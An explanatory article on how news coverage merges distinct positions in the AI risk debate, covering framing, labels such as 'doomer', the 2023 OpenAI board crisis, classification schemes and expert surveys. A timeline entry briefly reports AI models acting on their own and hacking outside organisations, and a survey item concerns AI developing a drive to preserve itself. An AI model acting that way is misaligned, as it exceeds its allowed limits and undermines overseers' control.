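# How News Media Report the Many Separate Positions in AI Risk Debates

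## The positions in the AI risk debate and how news frames work

The AI risk debate is the public argument over what harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely and how near that harm is, and what companies and governments should do about it. Its participants include computer scientists who think AI may kill everyone, sociologists and campaigners who worry about harms AI already causes, writers who doubt that today's systems are as impressive as many people think, and politicians who mainly want their own country to build the strongest systems first. Most of the public follows the debate through the news, and journalists have to compress it. This often leads to merging, which means presenting people whose claims, reasons or demands differ as if they held the same position.

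On 18 November 2026, for example, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, used the New York Times' DealBook Summit to call for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs, as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told the summit that racing in a fog was bad and that the industry needed caution more than speed. But he also argued that developers can only learn to make the technology safe by facing problems in the real world, according to IT之家's *马斯克、奥尔特曼、纳德拉等人出席 DealBook 峰会，回应热点问题* (2026), a Chinese news report on the day. Around the same time, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He put the chance of AI taking control at 50%, a remark that La Nación's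 *La razón más probable por la que morirán* reported to Argentine readers.

An editor could truthfully put Altman, Hendrycks and Christiano under the headline "AI figures warn of danger". Readers would not learn from it that Hendrycks wants to stop the kind of work that Altman expects to bring safety, or that Christiano thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even if governments responded as well as he can realistically imagine.

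### The questions in dispute

A person's position is easier to report as a set of answers to separate questions than as a place on a scale from calm to alarmed. Seven questions come up again and again:

- Could AI cause human extinction or an equally permanent disaster (an existential risk)?
- How likely is that?
- How soon could systems capable of it exist?
- How hard would it be to prevent?
- How much do present harms matter beside it, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, job loss and environmental cost?
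- Should developers stop, slow down, carry on under rules, or speed up?
- Who should act: the companies, a national legislature, a regulator with the power to block a model, or several states together?

Estimates of how likely AI is to kill everyone vary widely. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving sees "about a 50% chance we all die" from smarter-than-human AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but explains that he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects to assigning any probability to doom, though it accepts that AI brings real risks that governments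 must deal with.

People also disagree about timing. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The article also reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental discovery.

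The same survey also shows that respondents' answers to one question only loosely predict their answers to another. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good, and a little under 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. So at least roughly a quarter of respondents saw the danger as plausible but did not ask for a slowdown. The sample is small, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by rounding.

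### Seven recurring positions

Seven combinations of answers are common enough to name. They describe what people argue, and one person can hold two at once or move between them.

Those who want to halt development think that nobody can yet build the most powerful systems safely. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He once favoured narrow technical rules, but says that companies blocked them for years and that "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds superintelligence with what it knows now, "it would go catastrophically wrong".

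Others want to continue with safeguards. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 post that people might lose control of a superintelligence. He also urged the industry to "build a technology which delivers a positive future for humanity", which he strongly believes is possible provided that companies change course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* pairs his post with a response from Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

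The best-known advocate of coordinated slowing is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he called for companies to raise their models' abilities more slowly and use the time gained to work on safeguards, with outside evaluators working inside the leading firms. He said he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

People who put present harms first often regard talk of extinction as part of the problem. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that "the binary between AI apocalypse and AI redemption" draws attention away from data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Many researchers also have more immediate worries. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* reports that a University College London team asked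 more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and their answers were very different from the headlines about existential threat.

Sceptics of current methods doubt that today's systems are on the way to becoming the AI that the warnings describe. Eryk Salvaggio calls himself a "skeptical realist" who looks at what systems can do and how people use them. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), he writes that he met "an unshakable belief in imagined threats" at a conference on AGI. Scepticism about extinction does not always rest on technical doubt. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball treats the destruction of humanity as a story that the industry has imposed.

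Advocates of open development see control of AI by a few companies as the main danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger" because AI will stand between people and most of their information. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, argues in Newcomer's *13 Videos from CVAI* that a world of many moderately capable models would be safer because no single company or person could do outsized harm.

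The last position favors developing AI quickly to compete with other countries. TVW reports that President Donald Trump stresses the need to beat China, has signed executive orders to limit state regulation, and prefers a voluntary scheme in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models before release. Hemant Taneja, who heads the investment firm General Catalyst, is less alarmed about this rivalry. He calls China a serious risk but thinks America's "bottom-up entrepreneurial ecosystem" is still far ahead.

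### Where people who agree part company

Several of these positions share a fear of concentrated power but draw opposite demands from it. LeCun and Babuschkin conclude that more people should have their own models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also worries about concentration and sees the contests between the US and China and between companies as struggles for dominance. He concludes that developers of the most advanced systems should slow down, as he told a WIRED panel summarised in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. On the DealBook stage, Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak raised the same worry against Hendrycks, arguing that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak also thinks today's models already count as AGI, which is earlier than many alarmed people expect it, but he strongly disagrees with them about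 the remedy.

A debate format can hide this kind of difference. In the Munk Debate of June 2023, a public contest over whether AI poses an existential threat, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued the same side. LeCun saw AI's dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could advance enough in the near term to threaten humanity, and thought job losses and disinformation more pressing. A writer on the forum LessWrong, in *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, recalls finding both convincing but being unable to fit their arguments together. A commenter there made a similar point about the other side, saying that Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rate the danger of AI alike and disagree mainly about how hard it is to prevent. If that is right, a report that gives only their level of concern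 leaves out the disagreement that explains why Altman builds these systems and Yudkowsky wants them shut down.

By the end of November 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were all asking for tighter limits, but they were proposing different ones. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports in its headline that the leading companies want state regulation and shared guardrails, then describes their proposals separately in the text. Amodei wants legislation because a single company can break a voluntary promise. His outline includes compulsory risk assessments even for unreleased models, independent audits, a regulator that can block a model, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build still more capable ones. Altman and his co-founder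 Greg Brockman want commercial and national competition to continue, partly as a counterweight to concentrated power. They ask for common standards so that careful companies do not lose ground, with proof of safeguards before anyone crosses the next capability threshold.

Amodei treats competition mainly as a pressure that law must restrain, while Altman and Brockman also see it as a protection. A news article can explain this difference in its second paragraph, though the headline is too short for it.

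### Separate organisations and real alliances

No organisation represents these people, and their institutions have different goals. MIRI and the Center for AI Safety work on catastrophic risk. Heidy Khlaaf, who warned the WIRED panel about using AI in nuclear operations, works at the AI Now Institute and complains that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. Natalie Foster, on the same panel, co-founded the Economic Security Project and talks about workers who may end up in new jobs without social protection. The writers in Breakthrough Journal come from environmental policy, where they spent years arguing against predictions of technological catastrophe.

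The parties to the debate also have different financial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI, while Hendrycks wants to stop its largest training runs. Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Babuschkin's new company sells businesses models they can own and run themselves, which is also what he recommends in response to the danger he describes. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but readers would want to know about it.

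Some of the people in the AI risk debate do form clusters. *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (Tiku, 2026) describes a community, once at the margins of the technology industry, that is gaining influence fast. Some people Christiano could count as colleagues are similarly alarmed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fears that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, sees a one-in-three chance that companies will develop superintelligence within a year. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. People also move between institutions. Khlaaf used to work on safety at OpenAI, and Hendrycks advised several AI companies until hours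 before he spoke at DealBook, where he accused Anthropic of having no safety plan.

Links like these show acquaintance, shared belief or a shared funder. Coordination means acting on an agreed plan, so a reporter who alleges coordination needs evidence of that plan. Coordination does happen, usually over something narrow. In the same week that their ideas about AI regulation diverged, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined five other technology companies in a statement backing the US government's call to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

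### Frames and the terms that go with them

A reporter with six hundred words cannot print every source's answers to seven questions, and must choose what to keep and what to put first. Those choices make up the frame. In a 1993 article, the American political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the definition that much of the research still uses. He wrote that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. A single text need not include all four.

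Three American reports from 14 to 16 September 2026 show how much freedom journalists have in choosing what to report. Amodei had just published his essay, and former Anthropic researchers had publicly expressed their fears.

ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), written by Max Zahn of ABC News, opens by reporting that the industry's most powerful executives "warned of a grave threat posed by the technology" and called for a slowdown. Zahn presents the technology as the problem, slowing it as the remedy, and the people building it as the authorities on both. Lennard sees the problem as harm already under way, considers executives who profit a cause of it, and blames them for their warnings as well. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press report, Veiga (2026) leaves the problem open, describing a long-running debate over whether advanced AI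 could escape human control and whether the companies are doing enough to prevent it.

Zahn's opening is accurate, since executives did ask for a slower pace, but it merges the companies' positions. It presents one threat and one demand from rival companies, although their proposals of 30 November showed that they planned to meet the threat in different ways. Veiga uses little extra space in his opening to tell readers that there is something to settle.

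The same fact can also support opposite frames. According to an article in Breakthrough Journal, the most extreme concern often comes from the people developing the technology. Some commentators take this as proof that the danger is serious, and others as a sign that the companies want an excuse to cut their spending.

Sociologists use "frame" more broadly, to mean the schemas of interpretation through which people make sense of events. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) use it this way in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They ran computer models over millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI to find recurring topics, and discussed the topics in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three debates across the material. The first, about method, is whether people design AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as developers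 add computing power. The second, about mind, is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something humanlike. The third, about morality, is above all whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Their material ends in 2024, before the events now in the news, but the finding still applies to coverage of those events. A story that sorts everyone by how fast they want AI to develop covers only one of the three debates. It misses the disagreement about what an AI system is, which divides Salvaggio and Scher before either discusses policy.

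Four more terms come from research on news and politics:

- A conflict frame builds a report around a fight between sides, usually two. Constantin's headline set Hendrycks against Hodak, although three other people spoke on the panel.
- Standing means that the media treat someone as a person with a voice on the matter, usually by quoting them. For an article in MIT Technology Review, journalists interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, among them Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and so gave them standing, though under the label in the title of Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.
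- Agenda-setting is the influence of coverage on which issues people think important, whatever they conclude about them. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, answering a listener who thought dangers such as chatbot addiction were already familiar, replied that she keeps "seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction", according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*.
- False balance gives opposed claims equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is unequal. A broadcaster who gave equal time to "AGI is impossible" and "AGI is here or nearly here" would be matching about 4% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey against about 47%.

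Research on climate reporting, where a strong scientific consensus made equal time for both sides misleading, did much to popularize the idea of false balance. The idea fits AI less well because there is no comparable consensus on extinction risk, so equal space for two views on that question may be fair. Equal space for two views can still mislead if researchers hold more than two.

### Timeline, 2014 to December 2026

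| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the extinction argument to a wide readership. |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter on research to keep AI beneficial. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| March 2023 | A Future of Life Institute letter asks for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. |
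| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, with signatures from the heads of leading AI companies. |
| June 2023 | Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark face LeCun and Mitchell in the Munk Debate. |
| November 2023 | The British government hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. |
| October 2025 | A Future of Life Institute statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until conditions on safety and public support are met. |
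| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models acted on their own and hacked outside organisations. |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns publicly from Anthropic and accuses it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen). |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier". |
| 3 October 2026 | *Time* publishes Irving's essay. |
| 18 November 2026 | Hendrycks calls for an indefinite pause at the DealBook Summit. |
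| 30 November to 4 December 2026 | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI call for limits on AI and propose different ones (Portfolio). |

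## Naming the sides: two camps, three camps or separate questions

A reporter who writes that one side answered another has already decided who belongs to each side. Journalists and researchers have sorted the people in the AI risk debate into two camps, three sides or four narratives. Some writers instead report what each person thinks about particular questions. Any grouping puts some people in a group they would reject, and more accurate descriptions usually take more words.

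### Two camps

The two-camp story has two common versions. In one, doomers who expect AI to destroy humanity face accelerationists who want to build it as fast as possible. In the other, people in "AI safety", who mostly worry about future systems, face people in "AI ethics", who put present harms first.

The New Yorker summed up Marantz's *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* (2024) as a contrast between people who think machine intelligence will transform humanity for the better and people who fear it may destroy us, but many people hold both views. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has studied the AI safety scene around San Francisco, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that people in the scene agree that generative AI is "both a source of incredible promise and incredible peril".

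Writers who know that two camps are too few sometimes mention another in passing. A December 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, which Obsolete reproduces in part, set the people it called doomers against accelerationists, then mentioned AI ethics in parentheses. The article acknowledged that ethics researchers exist but still presented the debate as a contest between the other two groups.

Critics who are not AI experts are even harder to place in a camp. *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (The New York Times, June 2026) described Americans who think technology companies care more about making money from AI than about its effect on ordinary people. They expect AI to benefit the very rich and hurt the middle and working classes, and they want regulation, or at least a public debate before AI becomes entrenched. Calling them doomers would imply that they fear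 human extinction, which the article does not report.

Still, two groups do appear if the question is how fast AI development should go. When Anthis and colleagues asked AI professionals about the morality of AI, the answers broadly fell into two categories. Some people stressed risks and favoured caution, while others stressed benefits and favoured continued or faster development. Few gave weight to both. But the cautious ones had very different reasons. One, Deepak, compared AI companies to the British traders who bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold it back to India. He feared that a few companies or countries could now manipulate the whole world. He and Yudkowsky might both vote to slow down, but their reasons have little in common.

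In a short item about a yes-or-no decision, such as a vote on pausing AI training, reporters can divide people into two groups. They should name the groups after the decision, as supporters and opponents of the pause, because the vote shows only their position on the pause.

### The word "doomer"

"Doomer" is older than the current AI debate. In the 2000s people used it for those who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. In arguments about climate change it usually means someone who thinks it's too late to prevent catastrophe, and people who want action use it as a criticism. The AI debate nearly reverses this usage, since people who oppose restrictions often use the word for those who want action.

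An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, did much to spread the AI meaning of "doomer". Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told TechTarget that its members are among the main drivers of talk about doomerism. He called the word "basically a group signifier" that marks the speaker as an accelerationist and the target as an opponent. In 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete.

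Journalists use the word "doomer" without necessarily sharing that purpose. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) applies it to Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and to the researchers who published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful and then destroys humanity. All of them fear that time is short. But Soares thought it was already too late to put adequate technical safeguards in place and that the only option left was to raise the alarm, while Tegmark complained that AI companies still had no plan to keep control.

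Few of the people described as doomers seem to accept the name. Kaplan, an anthropologist, said he had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer, though his experience was of one region's scene. TechTarget notes that some people do use the word for themselves.

The word "doomer" also covers opinions that lead to different conclusions. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an online explainer, separates people who think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifices from people who think it is highly probable. Many AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies are in the first group, while Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are in the second.

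*Some reasons to not say "Doomer"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that the label turns a belief into an identity. Someone who says "given this evidence, I believe X" can change their mind when the evidence changes, but a "doomer" has an identity to defend, and other people become "not-Doomers" by contrast. The post offers no measurement of this psychological effect, but a reporter can easily avoid the problem by describing the belief instead.

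The alternative labels also have problems. "AI safety" includes researchers who think extinction is unlikely. In the discussion of *What's in a name?*, a post about the term "AI pessimist", one contributor doubted that optimism and pessimism reveal much about anyone's views and was unconvinced by another suggestion, "AI prepper". The contributor liked "AI risk skeptics" for people who doubt the danger. That term is clearer because it specifies what they are sceptical about, but it doesn't show whether they doubt only the risk of extinction or the risk of any serious harm.

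### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

The most dramatic illustration of the two-camp story came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. The board gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

Reporters had almost no official explanation for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, but they had a ready-made division to explain it with. The Economist presented the dismissal as the most dramatic sign yet of a split in Silicon Valley between "doomers" and "boomers". In a New York Times column on 22 November, Kevin Roose described a fight between people who saw AI as a transformative tool and people who saw it as something like an alien life form. He called them Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan, and wrote that capitalism had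 won.

The story was plausible. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe. A third, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, co-led its work on controlling superintelligence.

But the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, ran Quora, which sells access to AI chatbots, and he kept his seat after Altman returned. Three days after helping to remove Altman, Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding his return. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive, had publicly worried about extinction and favoured slowing AI down. He nevertheless contradicted the two-camp story on 20 November, writing that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

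Later accounts mostly support Shear. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had found that the board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full review, and the company had an interest in that conclusion. But Toner, who had no such interest, also talked mainly about honesty when she gave her account in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

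Safety was still part of the dispute. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and directors who thought the technology was dangerous had more reason to care whether he told them the truth. A fair summary would be that the board stopped trusting Altman, partly because of what he told them about safety. That is quite different from a battle between people who wanted to stop AI and people who wanted to speed it up.

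In newspaper texts from January 2018 to June 2024, Anthis and colleagues found a topic they labelled "OpenAI", in which "ousted" and "altman" came directly after the company's name. This shows how closely newspapers associated OpenAI with Altman's dismissal, but not how often they explained it as a fight between two camps.

### Three sides

In 2023, the author of *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* proposed a scheme with three sides:

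- Doomers worry most that AI will end the world. The author's examples include Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
- Boosters worry most that panic and regulation will prevent AI from doing enormous good. Examples are the investor Marc Andreessen and LeCun.
- Realists worry most about how powerful people will use AI. Examples are Mitchell, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

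The scheme is useful because each pair of sides shares a view that the third does not. Doomers and Realists agree that AI poses serious risks, which Boosters play down. Realists and Boosters agree that existential risk should not be a big worry now. Doomers and Boosters agree that something like AGI could arrive within a few years, which Realists tend to doubt.

Changing the motion of a debate therefore changes the teams. Only Boosters support the motion that over-regulation threatens humanity more than under-regulation, and only Realists oppose the motion that AGI is likely within five years. The author also guessed how each side would see the European Union's AI Act as it then stood. Realists would welcome it as a start on problems such as invasion of privacy, Boosters would say that it stifled innovation, and Doomers would say that it ignored the main danger. A report on "critics of the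 Act" could then quote a Booster and a Doomer without telling readers that the Booster wanted less regulation and the Doomer wanted different regulation.

Commenters quickly found people the scheme misplaced. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, say that AI could be catastrophic but build it anyway. The author suggested splitting the Boosters into people who think an existential catastrophe unlikely and people who think it a real problem that developers will solve. The author also conceded that the scheme describes positions better than it describes people, after hearing Mitchell acknowledge that existential risk was possible, though a lower priority than other problems. Another commenter objected that the label "Realist" implies that the others are unrealistic.

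The Realists are also an odd alliance. Gebru fears what large technology companies will do with AI, while Klon Kitchen, an American national security analyst whom the author lists beside her, fears what China will do with it. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, first published in the New York Times in September 2023, divides the debate differently. Its Doomsayers include Bengio and Hinton, and its Reformers include Gebru and others who campaign against present harms. Its Warriors, whom the essay criticises, speak of competition and national security and include Altman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Kitchen's fear of China would put him among the Warriors, so he is Gebru's ally under one scheme and in a rival faction under the other.

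Dividing the debate into three sides works best in a story about why two critics of the AI companies are attacking each other, or why two allies in a debate contradict each other, as in the Munk Debate. In a short item, the reporter needs only the question the two people disagree on and can leave out the names of the sides.

### Four narratives

The best-known four-part scheme classifies narratives about generative AI. It comes from *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, a short article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024). According to the "existential risk" narrative, AI could escape human control, with possibly catastrophic results. According to the "effective accelerationist" narrative, AI's benefits far outweigh its risks, and existential risks are zero or close to it. The "real, immediate societal risks" narrative focuses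 on harms such as deepfake pornography and environmental damage, and treats talk of extinction as a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later rejected this last claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to the "balanced risks" narrative, governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

This scheme is better than the others in two respects. It classifies stories, so one person can tell more than one. It also has a place for people who worry about both extinction and present harms. Under the three-sided scheme, they have to choose between Doomers and Realists.

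This grouping leaves out people who mainly doubt that current methods will lead to powerful AI and people who mainly want to beat China. The existential risk narrative also combines people who want to halt AI with people who want to keep building it carefully.

Accelerationists are hard to define even when they have their own category. Kaplan told TechTarget that they want to build AI quickly even if it wipes out humanity, because intelligence itself would advance. Under Gilardi's definition, they think extinction will not happen. Some may hold the first view and others the second, so an article that mentions only "accelerationists" hides an important difference. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved a future more than humans did. Sun doesn't think most people in the AI companies agree with him.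 She has also met researchers who build the technology despite seeing some chance that it will kill everyone, and neither definition describes them well.

The four narratives are not based on a count. The medical database MEDLINE lists the article by Gilardi and colleagues as editorial and opinion, and Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI* reports that they called for empirical research on the narratives and the interests behind them.

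Even a faithful summary can blur the categories. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) says accelerationists argue that the benefits outweigh "the (minimal) risks". The article it summarizes describes only the existential risks as close to zero, so its definition better fits someone who expects real but manageable problems from AI.

The four narratives are useful in an article about coverage or public argument, where stories are the subject, but a news item about a particular person seldom needs them.

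### Do people's views form clusters?

A one-word label would tell readers a lot if people's answers to different questions reliably went together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on whether they do. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

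Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew a network that linked two answers when their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. He saw two worldviews in the network. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to agree that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

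The network shows that some beliefs go together, but not that experts divide into two groups. A correlation of 0.25 is weak because one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field reports no test of whether two groups fit the respondents better than one group, three groups or a continuous spread.

Field's own totals suggest a lot of overlap between the two worldviews. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, although Field assigns them to opposite worldviews. A person can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to work on it. Another 57% figure was for agreement that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare, and answers to that statement had little connection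 with answers to the rest.

Field suggests that sceptics may not know the safety literature. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, only 15% agreed that humans can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the causation could run the other way. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and an ordinary WIRED article as a baseline, and found no clear change in opinion. Reading one short text is a weak test of what years of reading might do, but the result does not support the idea that information alone would change sceptics' minds.

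Other researchers simplified the finding when they repeated it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), published a month later, credits Field with identifying "two polarized camps" among experts, one with a low p(doom) and one with a high one. Field's paper reports how far its respondents agreed with statements and gives no p(doom) estimates from them.

Researchers who asked different questions have found more variety. Anthis and colleagues drew on 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviews. They found that people divided differently over method and mind than over speed. One interviewee, Raymond, thought that AI might pull humanity out of its "downward spiral", called an existing system an "early proto-entity", and feared conflict between humans and digital minds. A single label would leave out at least one of these views. However, there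 were only 44 interviewees, all found through LinkedIn, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common such combinations are.

A survey by Responsible AI UK found still more variety. Researchers described their greatest worry in their own words, and only 3% named a threat to human existence, which was not among the top ten concerns. Because the question asked for the greatest worry, the other 97% may include people who think extinction is quite possible.

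The number of clusters depends on the question. Counting two is defensible on how fast to develop AI, and Field's statements show two loose groups of beliefs. None of these studies tested whether people divide into three sides or four narratives.

### Reporting answers instead of camps

A New York Times feature asked eight people separate questions about several topics. One of them, Marcus, says in *Where is AI headed?* that he helped to anchor "the skeptics corner". But all eight expected AI to have a big impact on coding, and Marcus was among those who expected a large impact on education. A headline about sceptics and believers would have left out both facts.

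This method takes up space, and it can make people look more isolated than they are. Supporters of a pause may disagree about everything else and still vote together, and a reader who sees eight people's opinions listed separately may not notice that five of them would support the same bill. A reporter can prevent this by also saying who agrees on the decision at hand.

The table below places the same five people under each scheme. In the three-sided scheme, the placements of Yudkowsky, LeCun and Mitchell come from the scheme's source, which also describes Bengio's debating position as a Doomer one. The remaining placements follow from the definitions, and an editor could reasonably dispute some of them.

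| Person | Two camps | Three sides | Four narratives | Separate answers: existential risk, and what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomer | Doomer | Existential risk | Extinction almost certain; shut development down |
| Yoshua Bengio | Doomer | Doomer | Balanced risks | Serious, as is concentrated power; leading developers should slow down |
| Sam Altman | Accelerationist in the November 2023 story; doomer by his signature on the 2023 extinction statement | Booster, if the side includes people who think the danger solvable | Existential risk or balanced risks | Serious but solvable; keep building under common standards |
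| Yann LeCun | Accelerationist | Booster | Effective accelerationist | Close to zero; spread control of AI widely |
| Melanie Mitchell | Neither | Realist | Immediate societal risks | Possible but a lower priority; deal with job losses and disinformation |

Yudkowsky and LeCun are at opposite ends in every scheme, but where the other three belong depends on the scheme. Bengio is with Yudkowsky unless there is a category for people with both kinds of worry. Mitchell fits neither of two camps, so a reporter who has to choose one may put her with LeCun, as the Munk Debate did. Altman can be in either camp, depending on whether the reporter looks at what he signed or what he builds.

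The schemes differ in how they classify the people between Yudkowsky and LeCun, including the head of OpenAI, so an editor who tests a scheme only on those two will think it works. Describing the people in between accurately takes only a little more space. "AI doomer Yoshua Bengio" is four words, and "Yoshua Bengio, who fears both extinction and concentrated power and wants leading developers to slow down" is sixteen. For five people, the difference is about 60 words, or a tenth of a 600-word article.

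## Choosing whom to quote

An accurate description helps only the people whose views appear in the article. Most readers will not learn that a position exists unless a source or reporter states it in the news, however many people hold it.

By choosing whom to quote, a reporter largely decides what the argument is about. For example, an article on Hendrycks's call for a pause could quote two chief executives, one who wants common safety standards and one who fears losing to China. The article would look balanced, but it would leave out the view that today's models are overrated and the view that a pause does nothing for people whom AI already harms.

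### Why the same people keep appearing

Reporters usually choose sources under pressure. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a Reuters Institute study of the academics who appear in AI news, includes UK technology journalists' accounts of these pressures. Deadlines are tight, and some tabloids and online outlets set traffic targets. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may say nothing usable. One journalist said that broadcasters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with them for too long.

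Some journalists also admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles or from press releases. A reader who sees the same professor quoted in four newspapers may think that four reporters independently chose him as a source, even if three of them copied the quote from the first.

Companies make themselves easy to quote. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day mentioning AI, and many university press offices cannot match that effort. Companies also control reporters' access to unreleased models.

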